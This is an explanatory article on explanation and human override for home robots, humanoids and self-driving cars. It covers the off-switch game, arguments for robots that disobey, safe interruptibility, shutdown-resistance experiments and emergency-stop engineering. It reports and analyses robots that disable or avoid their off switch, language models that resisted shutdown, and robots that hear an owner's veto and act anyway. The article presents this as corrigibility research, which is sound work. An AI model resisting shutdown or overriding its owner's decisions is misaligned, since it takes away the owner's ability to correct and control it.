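# Explanation and human override in home robots and self-driving cars

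## What explanation and override mean for a machine that can move

Explanation and human override are two design requirements for embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body, such as home robots and self-driving cars. An explanation tells a person why a machine did, is doing or will do something. An override is any human act that stops, replaces or redirects what the machine is doing. The requirements are that an embodied agent should be able to explain its actions and that its owner or user should be able to override them. People make similar demands of software assistants, AI systems that act only through text, files and programs, but the demands are harder to meet when the system has a body, and failing to meet them has more serious consequences.

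If a home robot is carrying a pan of hot oil and a small child runs into its path, a parent's intervention has to work within a second or two. Shouting "stop" may be a mistake, because a robot that halts suddenly can spill the oil. By contrast, if a software assistant deletes the wrong file from a laptop, the user can restore it from a backup the next morning and read the log to find out what happened.

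### Four differences a body makes

A home robot that handles hot, heavy or sharp things can injure someone through an ordinary mistake, and an injury such as a burn can't be undone. The difference from software is not absolute. A software assistant can also do lasting harm by sending money to a stranger or publishing a private letter, and most of a home robot's mistakes, such as putting a cup in the wrong cupboard, do no lasting damage.

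People also have very little time to react. A child running at two metres a second crosses a four-metre kitchen in two seconds, which is long enough for an adult to press a button or shout a word but too short to read a paragraph. Software can act faster than anyone can follow, but its user can usually make it wait for approval before a risky step, and the delay does little harm. A robot already carrying the pan can't wait as safely.

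Besides the owner who bought it and the user it is serving, a robot can affect bystanders, who never agreed to its presence. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021), a paper on the explanations robots owe the people around them, describes a case from Pittsburgh. A Starship delivery robot waiting at a street corner for the crossing light blocked the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed, trapping the student. The designers later promised to change the robot's mapping, but that did not help the student at the time.

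The Pittsburgh robot caused harm by standing still, so a stop button would have changed nothing. A safe state is a condition in which a machine can stay without endangering anyone. For a software assistant, doing nothing is usually a safe state. The robot with the pan may first have to set it flat on a counter three steps away, and a car in the fast lane of a motorway may have to reach the hard shoulder. A machine can therefore need to move further before it can stop safely, and it has to be working well enough to do so.

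### Explanations before, during and after an action

An explanation before the action lets people object or take precautions. If the robot announces that it is about to carry hot oil to the sink, the owner can tell it to wait and a grandmother can keep her grandchild out of the way. During the action, the robot has time only for a light, a tone or a few words such as "hot pan, keep back", mostly to warn bystanders. Afterwards, there is time for detail. The owner wants to know whether to let the robot near the stove again, an engineer wants to find the fault, and an investigator looking into an injury wants a record that does not depend on the manufacturer's word.

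Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot working among people must explain its actions by cause, purpose and norm: what process led to the action, what the robot was trying to achieve, and which social or moral rule it was keeping or breaking. They imagine a robot that stays still despite a low battery because a child is blocking its charging station. An explanation that leaves out the child makes this look like a failure to recharge. Causes matter most when something goes wrong. A robot that drops an object because its gripper failed needs a different repair from one that let go because it wrongly believed a user had told it to, even though the two drops can look the same to an observer.

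Whether an explanation is useful can depend on its timing. In another case from Arnold and colleagues, a robot was patrolling a boardwalk near Los Angeles to advise people against littering when a fight broke out nearby. A distressed bystander pressed its buttons to summon the police, but the buttons did not call them, and the robot went on its way. Arnold and colleagues suggest that such a robot could state its role and tasks before anyone asks, and add that only an authorised city official can redirect it. That would not have brought the police, but the bystander might have gone to a phone sooner. They do not want a running commentary, though. A robot avoiding obstacles in a corridor need not explain each turn, just as people pass one another in a hallway without speaking.

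A machine can give a fluent, plausible explanation that is wrong about why it acted. A faithful explanation reports the causes that actually produced the action. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a robot that apologises for hurting someone and adds that it was just trying to help. They call this statement "crass and manipulative" if nothing in the robot's design corresponds to helping. A listener cannot tell from the words alone whether an explanation is faithful. The alternative is inspection, which means examining the machine's records or internal workings, but owners seldom have the tools or time to do this.

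### Levels of override

"Override" covers several different acts. With the robot and the pan, a person might do any of these:

- Stop it. The robot halts where it is. An emergency stop is a dedicated control that brings a machine to a halt whatever its software is doing.
- Pause it. The robot puts the pan down somewhere safe and picks the task up again once the child has gone.
- Correct it. The robot keeps the task but changes how it does it, for instance by going round the other side of the table.
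- Take control. A person moves the machine directly, through a steering wheel or a handheld controller, or from another building by teleoperation, which is direct control of a machine's movements by a person elsewhere.
- Forbid something in advance. The owner rules that the robot may not carry hot pans while the child is at home.
- Withdraw a permission. After a spill, the owner bars the robot from the stove for good, or ends a remote worker's access to its cameras.

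These acts require different amounts of knowledge. Anyone can hit a stop button, though it helps only where halting is safe. A correction works if the person can see what the machine is getting wrong and say so in words it can use. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on a simulated robot contest, describes a general-purpose AI model directing two robot arms. The model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it properly. With an added instruction to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The correction was easy because the fault was visible and the failed lift, being simulated, hurt nobody. In a home, a robot lifting a real pot of soup might spill it before a parent could correct the grip.

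Forbidding in advance takes the hurry out of the decision, and it is also where override and explanation come closest together. Arnold and colleagues work through a toy case in which a robot goes shopping for its owner under two written rules: leave the shop holding as many items as possible, and do not shoplift. They write the second rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For every item *x*:

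G ¬(holding(*x*) ∧ ¬bought(*x*) ∧ leftStore)

G means "now and at every later moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the robot must never be outside the shop holding something it has not bought. Each rule also has a priority. The robot will not break a higher-priority rule even once to avoid any number of breaches of a lower-priority one. When two rules have equal priority, the robot prefers *k*₁ breaches of a rule with weight *w*₁ to *k*₂ breaches of a rule with weight *w*₂ exactly when *k*₁*w*₁ is less than *k*₂*w*₂. In the toy case, the ban on shoplifting has the higher priority, so no quantity of goods can outweigh it.

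A person can read such a rule, see that the robot is following it, and correct it if it is wrong. An owner could in principle put "never carry a hot pan near a child" above every chore in the same way. The robot would then apply the rule without exception, but only to what it perceives. If it mistakes a child for a laundry basket, it will apply the rule correctly and still carry the pan near the child.

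Designers must also decide whose commands a robot should obey. A bystander in the robot's path may need to stop it but should not be able to send it elsewhere, and a robot that accepts spoken corrections can hear them from anyone in the room. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has released a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model built for robots. Such resistance protects the owner from strangers, but the robot must still yield at once when someone entitled to override it objects.

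### Reasons for the two requirements, and doubts about them

The most obvious reason for override is safety, since a person nearby may notice something the machine has missed. Another is the owner's authority over their home, where they may want a robot to stop simply because they don't want it there. Explanation has more to do with matching trust to ability, so that people rely on the machine for what it does well and watch it closely where it does badly. Experiments have tested whether people manage this with robots. Accountability needs both explanation and override, since it is hard to say who is responsible for an injury without knowing why the machine moved as it did and who could have prevented it.

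There are serious doubts about both explanation and override. Untrained people may override wrongly, and turn a near miss into an accident by stopping the robot at the wrong moment. Explanations may mislead owners, leaving them more confident but no better informed. Good behaviour may also be enough evidence without an explanation, just as a passenger learns more about a driver from a long record of safe journeys than from any account of the driver's reasoning.

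Arnold and colleagues grant part of this last point, noting that the chess-playing program AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves and plays no worse for it. They also report an argument by Robbins, who thinks the demand for explanation is misdirected. If people cannot accept a decision without a factual explanation, Robbins holds, then a system whose workings nobody can interpret should not be making that decision. In the kitchen, that would mean keeping such a system away from the hot pan instead of asking it to explain what it does with the pan. The argument is strong, but how much a robot would lose in practice depends on how much of its ability now comes from such systems.

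### From hand-written software to vision-language-action models

In older robots, engineers write the program for each task. One part of the code finds a pan in the camera image, another plans a path for the arm, and another drives the motors along it. If the robot swings too close to people, an engineer can find the line that sets the clearance and change the number. A vision-language-action model replaces much of this code with a single neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Engineers train the network on examples of the work by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its movements resemble the examples. The trained network may well keep the robot away from children, but it has no line of code that an engineer can edit to increase the distance. Instead, an owner can give the robot a different instruction, its makers can retrain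 the network, or a separate safety system can intervene. Some robot models also write out their reasoning before they act. Google DeepMind (2025) described one that "thinks before taking action and shows its process", though such text may not faithfully explain the robot's actions.

Neural networks appeal because of their results. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. On the harder of two object-selection tests, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it steered the robot from camera images, while a classical control stack succeeded in 30%. When the model instead chose from a menu of predefined movements, which a person could have followed more easily, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts on the simpler test. This was one company's trial on one robot,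 but it suggests that an owner who insists on readable software may for now get a less capable robot.

### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model to date. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. 凤凰网科技 notes that one model tracked the overall workflow while another moved the arms and hands, and that the company did not disclose the number of trials. The robot was less successful at household-style tasks. Among the task results in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rose over the previous model from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and setting it on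 a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush.

Even at 96%, the best of these success rates, a home robot that moved a hot pan once a day would fail about fifteen times a year. Most of those failures might be harmless (the robot gives up, or sets the pan down in the wrong place), but a success rate does not show how many are.

General-purpose language models, built mainly for text and code, can now also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded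 in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 43. A person can read the notes and code such a model writes, which a vision-language-action model does not provide, but the language model's network is no easier to interpret.

The models' abilities in that test were very uneven. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Across 90 episodes, all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. A person who can play a tune from memory can also put a plate in a rack, so an owner who judges the robot as they would a person will trust it with tasks it does badly.

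Such judgements also go out of date quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot-control systems across many benchmarks. Its measure of relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after growing 2.4-fold in the year before. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months. Robots remain slow, and most of the tasks set for real machines are still unsolved, but an owner who learned in August which jobs to keep away from the best of these systems would have needed to revise that list by the end of November.

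## The off-switch game: when a robot gains by letting its owner stop it

A stop button helps only if the robot leaves it working. Designers usually give a robot's software a goal to pursue as well as it can, which it can't do once the robot is switched off. Software that plans far enough ahead may therefore calculate that blocking its off switch would help with almost any goal, even if it has no instinct for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance.

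In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot does better by not disabling its off switch. They concluded that the robot should be unsure what its owner wants and should treat the owner's decision to stop it as evidence of what the owner wants.

### Three moves and a pan of stock

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is the best result for the human, but only the human knows how good or bad the action would be.

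Suppose a kitchen robot finds a pan of cloudy liquid on the stove. If the liquid is dirty water, pouring it away saves the owner a chore, which is worth +10. If it is stock for tonight's soup, pouring it away ruins dinner, which is worth −20. The robot gives dirty water a probability of 0.6 and stock 0.4. To get the expected value of each option, multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results:

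- Pour without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Ask an owner who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is the robot's best choice because the owner allows the pouring when it is useful and stops it when it isn't. The robot needs no extra rule about respecting the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with an owner who never makes mistakes, asking is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or harm. The gain from asking is the smaller of the benefit the robot would give up by switching off (6 in the kitchen) and the harm it would risk by acting (8).

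Real owners make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the owner gives the wrong answer, whatever is in the pan. Asking then yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

Asking beats switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%, so it is worth asking even an owner who is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Suppose the robot has watched this owner throw out similar pans for months, and puts the probability that the water is dirty at 0.95. Pouring without asking yields 8.5 and asking yields 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so asking is better only while *e* is below about 9.5%.

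| Owner's error rate | Value of asking, robot 60% sure | Value of asking, robot 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.50 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 8.98 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8.45 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.40 |
| 45% | −0.3 | 4.78 |
| Best option without asking | 0 (switch off) | 8.50 (pour) |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's worth, *U*, follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from waiting is

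Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is its slope, or how fast that probability rises with the action's worth. E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and its owner is discerning, so the robot should wait. If the owner's decisions have nothing to do with the action's worth, the slope is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

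"The Off-Switch Game" models an imperfect human who errs mostly when little is at stake. This assumption favors human override more than a fixed error rate would, perhaps too much for a kitchen emergency, where a startled person may judge worst when the stakes are highest.

### The case for a robot that sometimes disobeys

The arithmetic supports a serious objection to owner override. As robots improve, they will more often be both confident and right, while their owners keep making mistakes at the same rate, so at some point the owner's veto will do more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

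Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) generalize the objection in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, the human gives an order at each step and the robot chooses whether to follow it. Both want the same outcome, but the human sometimes orders the wrong thing. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the average extra reward it earns compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero. A robot that infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far, and acts on its best estimate, does at least as well on average, and does better unless the human's orders are always the best ones. The worse the human's judgement, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns from the orders.

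The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the human from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. They conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

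The kitchen example shows why the robot's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it should ask. A robot with no concept of stock may take nearly every pan of cloudy liquid for dirty water. Suppose it is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure, and its owner errs 20% of the time. It calculates an expected payoff of 8.5 for pouring the liquid away and 7.4 for asking, so it pours. At 60%, the payoffs are −2 for pouring and 3.2 for asking, so it should have asked. The objection to override is sound for a robot whose confidence is justified, but overconfidence is one of the main faults an owner needs to be able to correct.

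*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can undo the original result. For any error rate above zero, a confident enough machine will stop deferring. In one example, a digital assistant is 90% sure that its user will like an expensive hotel. Once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking.

Neth also separates deferring from listening. A robot that defers must accept the owner's answer, while one that listens can hear the answer and override it. If the owner errs 20% of the time, the kitchen robot that is 95% sure would hear "no", calculate an 83% chance that the owner was mistaken, and pour the pan away, so being consulted would give the owner no control. Designers made robots uncertain about human preferences because nobody can write those preferences down correctly. As Neth observes,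 they now have to give the robot the right starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Making a home robot permanently unsure is therefore no solution either, because it has many possible actions, and an owner who has to approve each one may stop reading the questions.

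### Delay, bystanders and unequal information

The game assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting for the human. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, identify this as one of three assumptions on which the result depends, along with a rational human and a single round of play. (The game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a wider framework in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.) If waiting reduces the payoff by *c*, the 95%-sure robot should ask only when 9.5 − 10.5*e* − *c* is more than 8.5. Once *c* exceeds 1, the robot should not wait even for an owner who never makes mistakes. If a child is running towards a robot holding hot oil, a second's delay could reduce the payoff by far more than that.

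Switching off is also harmless in the game. Suppose instead that the 95%-sure robot is carrying the oil, and stopping partway has a payoff of −5 because some of it spills. If the payoffs for continuing are the same as before, asking yields 9.25 − 15*e*, which beats continuing only when the owner's error rate, *e*, is below 5%, about half the earlier limit. Both losses are smallest before the robot picks up the pan, so that is the best time to ask permission.

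The game counts only what an outcome is worth to one human, so accounting for danger to bystanders means changing the payoffs. If hurrying past a visitor with the oil is worth +10 to the owner and −30 to the visitor, an owner thinking only of dinner will approve, and the deferential robot will obey. Designers could add the visitor's loss to the robot's payoff, but the owner's answers would then be wrong more often by that measure, and the robot would have less reason to defer to them. One reason to let bystanders stop the robot but not redirect it is that a visitor's shout is good evidence that the visitor is in danger but poor evidence of what the owner wants done with the pan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left games with a second human to future work.

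The owner may also be unable to see what the robot sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues studied this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), using the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for version 1.0 fails harmlessly on version 2.0 (−1), but code for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0 (−5). If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement therefore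 bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant has the same aims.

A home robot and its owner often have different information. For example, the robot can measure how hot the pan is, while the parent can see the child coming round the door. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot could pass on everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to the human at no loss. This is a formal argument for explanation, but the guarantee doesn't extend to partial explanations. In some of their examples, when limited communication is allowed, the robot's best policy is to defer less often. A robot with two seconds to explain itself in a kitchen can communicate very little.

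### Robots that learn from interruptions

An owner will stop a home robot many times, and a robot that learns from experience may learn to avoid the work that gets it stopped. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that earn most. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if it rains while the robot is outside, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for trying to fetch a box falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the outdoor work is more important.

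This robot only avoids the place where people interrupt it, but another might learn to disable the button. Software could also learn to switch itself off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning software, notes that software gains by doing so if being off scores zero and carrying on would score less than zero. Orseau and Armstrong wanted learning systems that neither avoid interruptions nor seek them.

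In Orseau and Armstrong's method, an interruption temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action without changing what the robot learns about its task. The robot should go on learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already come close to this. Q-learning values a move by assuming that the best available move will follow it, even if a person then forces a different one. Sarsa uses what actually happens next, including forced stops, so a robot that is often stopped outside learns that going outside tends to end badly. Orseau and Armstrong modified Sarsa to learn from the move it would have chosen instead of the forced one.

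Orseau and Armstrong's guarantees hold only in the long run, and for Q-learning and Sarsa the robot must keep exploring every situation. They did not know whether every learning method could be repaired as easily, for example those that adjust the robot's behaviour directly without estimating the value of each move.

Safe interruptibility is also in tension with the off-switch game. In the game, the robot learns something about what its owner wants from being stopped, but under Orseau and Armstrong's scheme it learns nothing about the task from a stop. An owner who halts the robot every time it reaches for the stock would like it to learn to leave the stock alone, without also learning to reach for it when nobody is looking. A designer who wants both has to separate "this action was wrong" from "this is where people stop me", and a button press doesn't show which the owner meant.

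### A stop control outside the robot's judgement

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot whose goal is itself faulty. In Carey's example, there is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has made a sign error. If so, half the time the robot counts a loss of 50 to the human as a gain of 54. The robot has no doubts about the faulty part of its goal, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to change course. The resulting losses lower the average payoff by 2.5. Since the best possible outcome is worth only 2, the human loses on average by using the robot, whatever they do.

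Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, regardless of what it calculates to be best. The human can now get an average payoff of 0.9 by ordering a cautious first move and then a shutdown. The protection fails if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which no shutdown order can take effect, because it will take that route. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can check rigorously, in a robot that has no incentive to remove or avoid it.

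*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to supply that incentive. It gives the robot separate goals of deferring to its owner and keeping the switch within reach. Both rank strictly above the task, so no amount of useful work can outweigh them. The robot no longer needs to be unsure of its owner's wishes, but the approach still relies on the robot's own software to apply the ranking.

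The off-switch game gives designers a good reason to build robots that ask when they are unsure. But a robot that is sure and wrong will not ask, so its owner needs a control that stops it even when it calculates that it should continue. That control will also work when the owner is wrong to press it, and experiments with drivers taking back control of automated cars have measured how badly people can perform when rushed. The control must also leave the robot in a safe state. Cutting the power will not do that if the robot needs its motors to stay upright.

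## The emergency stop on a robot that falls when its power is cut

Factories have long used the kind of stop control that Carey recommends, one that is simple enough to check and independent of the software that decides what the robot does. Pressing the red button on an industrial arm opens electrical contacts in a safety circuit, which opens the switches that feed the motors and cuts their power. The current that holds a brake off each joint also stops, so springs clamp the brakes shut. The arm's main software can't prevent this. A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button, so the most common fault in the circuit stops the arm instead of disabling the button.

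Engineers sort stops into three categories. The definitions come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and engineers apply them alongside ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a halt, then cuts the power.
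- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on.

According to the glossary entry *Stop Category* by the sensor maker wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 may be used for an emergency stop, but category 2 may not. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a fault or stray command can make it move again. On an arm bolted to the floor, categories 0 and 1 both end with the power off and the brakes on, and the arm can safely stay that way for a long time.

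Even in a factory, the emergency stop button is only a backup. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, calls it a "complementary protective measure", because designers are supposed to remove most of the danger by other means, such as fences.

### What happens when a walking robot loses power

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International led a study group on humanoid robots for the engineering association IEEE. The group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), explains that an emergency stop can't simply cut the power because the robot may fall over. Braking all the joints doesn't solve the problem, since engineers have to assume that a humanoid locked in position is unstable, like a shop mannequin without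 its stand.

The energy of the fall is the robot's mass times the strength of gravity times the height of its centre of mass. For a 30 kg home robot (about the weight of NEO, which has a soft body) with its centre of mass 0.9 m up, that gives

30 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 265 joules

A 20 kg sack dropped from 1.35 m hits the floor with about 265 joules of energy. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kg and 163 cm. If its centre of mass were 0.9 m above the floor, its fall would release about 583 joules.

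Both figures are upper bounds, because the centre of mass never quite reaches the floor and someone struck by a falling arm absorbs only part of the energy. The injury also depends on padding and on which part of the body the robot hits. For single robot arms, engineers have pain-based limits on how hard the machine may press or strike a person. Prather and Keller report that the equivalent limits for humanoids are completely unknown.

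If the robot's knees go limp, it drops almost as fast as an object in free fall, which covers 0.9 m in 0.43 seconds. If its joints lock, it topples more slowly but reaches further. The head of a stiff, evenly weighted robot 163 cm tall would hit the floor at nearly 7 metres a second. As an illustration, Prather and Keller suggest treating a circle around the robot, with a radius equal to its height, as the area it could fall into. For the average humanoid, that circle covers about 8.3 square metres, the floor area of a small kitchen.

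### Other ways to stop

Designers have several alternatives to cutting the power at once, but all of them need more of the robot to be working.

| Response | Motor power | Balance control | Cameras | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Freeze while standing | For as long as it stands | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Kneel, then cut the power | A few seconds | Needed | To avoid kneeling on anyone | Not needed |
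| Put down the load, then kneel | Longer | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Move away, then kneel | Longer | Needed while walking | Needed | Not needed |

A robot that freezes keeps both feet on the ground and its motors on. This is a category 2 stop, which is ruled out for emergencies. Freezing also fails in some cases where people most need it. If an owner presses the button because the robot is staggering, freezing relies on the balance control that has just gone wrong. If the battery runs out while the robot is frozen, it falls anyway, perhaps after everyone has stopped watching it. Prather and Keller suggest that a robot near a person should at least stand so that it would fall away from them if it lost power.

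Kneeling under power is a category 1 stop that leaves the robot in a position where its power can safely be cut. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, uses this kind of stop on Digit, its humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. When someone presses Digit's emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. If the power fails while a robot is kneeling down, it has less far to fall. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.45 m would release 132 joules in the fall. A small reserve of power in the joints, which Prather and Keller include in their ranking of stop behaviours, would let the robot finish kneeling after the main battery failed. The robot also needs clear space to kneel. Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid could trap a pet, a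 toddler or an elderly person, and a robot that kneels without checking for them could do the same.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video of Digit 5, Agility's newest model, which is due to ship in 2027. In the video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, without anyone pressing a button. It can also step aside or stand still, depending on what kind of human presence it detects. These protective reactions work only if the robot's cameras and software detect the person, and a promotional video can't show how often they would fail to. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that human override comes from a separate safety pendant, a handheld control that lets a manager stop the robot at once.

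Putting down the load before stopping matters most for a robot carrying hot oil. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers choose random moments to withdraw a robot's permission to act, then compare its response with an approved plan. A kitchen robot would need a different plan for each stage of the job. If it has just gripped the pan, it can let go. If it is pouring, it must first tilt the pan back, and if it is crossing the room, it has to find a counter. A robot helping someone out of bed cannot safely let go or kneel.

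These plans depend on cameras, arms and much of the software that the emergency stop was meant to bypass. If that software has crashed, the robot may stand there holding the pan. A designer could set a time limit of, say, three seconds, after which a simpler controller makes the robot kneel, even though some of the oil will probably spill.

Moving away from a person has a similar weakness, because the robot must see where everyone is, choose a clear path and walk it. Safety standards commonly forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, but Prather and Keller note that the extra movements a humanoid makes to reach a stable position could create them. For example, a robot that backs away from a child may walk into someone else. In Prather and Keller's most demanding category, the robot always moves so that a sudden loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby. It then needs no working parts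 after the failure, but it must have judged everyone's position correctly beforehand, and in a crowded kitchen there may be no safe direction to fall.

### Relying on the balance software

Engineers can rate buttons and relays by how often they fail. The robot Digit has a safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that can step in when the main control system makes a mistake. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives its rating as performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Prather and Keller explain that balancing doesn't fit such a scale because a robot can fall with every component working, depending on its posture, the floor and whatever has just bumped into it. They found no standard test for a balance function used for safety. A safety controller may therefore be very reliable at sending the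 command to kneel, but nobody can give a comparable figure for how reliably the robot carries it out.

The radio link can fail too. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that Digit once had a safety controller outside its body and would fall if it lost communication with that controller. Agility then put a safety controller on board and programmed Digit to make a controlled stop when it loses contact. Cutting the power is a sensible response to a lost signal on a fixed arm, but a walking robot has to be able to lower itself without outside help.

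Some engineers want robots to rely much less on full stops. Nathan Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which supplies the pendant for Digit 5. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, he argues that cutting the power to a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. He wants the robot to judge the situation and slow down, change course or pause, keeping full stops for serious cases. FORT sells safety systems, and part of his argument is about keeping robots productive, but he is right about the danger of a fall.

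Graded responses make sense as a first line of defence, because most encounters with a person only require the robot to slow down. They can't replace the emergency stop button, since they depend on the robot recognising that something is wrong. Sometimes a fall is the lesser harm. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* mentions a video of a humanoid having a "meltdown", an example of the uncontrolled movement that a faulty motor or sensor could cause. A robot that is thrashing its arms or crushing someone's hand should lose power even if it then collapses. In one workable design, the first press starts a controlled descent, and an independent timer cuts the power if the robot has not finished within a few seconds. A second press could cut the power immediately.

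### Safety standards for walking robots

Existing standards cover parts of this problem, but none covers a walking robot in a home. *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice of a proposed new standard from the British standards body BSI, lists the gaps in the industrial standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes machines that balance actively. Prather and Keller conclude that makers of robots that balance actively cannot promise to prevent all falls, only reduce the risk and measure what remains. For that they need agreed stability tests, which do not yet exist.

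The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It is now a committee draft, the stage at which a committee of experts reviews the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication would be due around mid-2028. Novanta, which is helping to draft the standard, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. The finished standard may therefore let each manufacturer choose whether its robot kneels or stops some other way.

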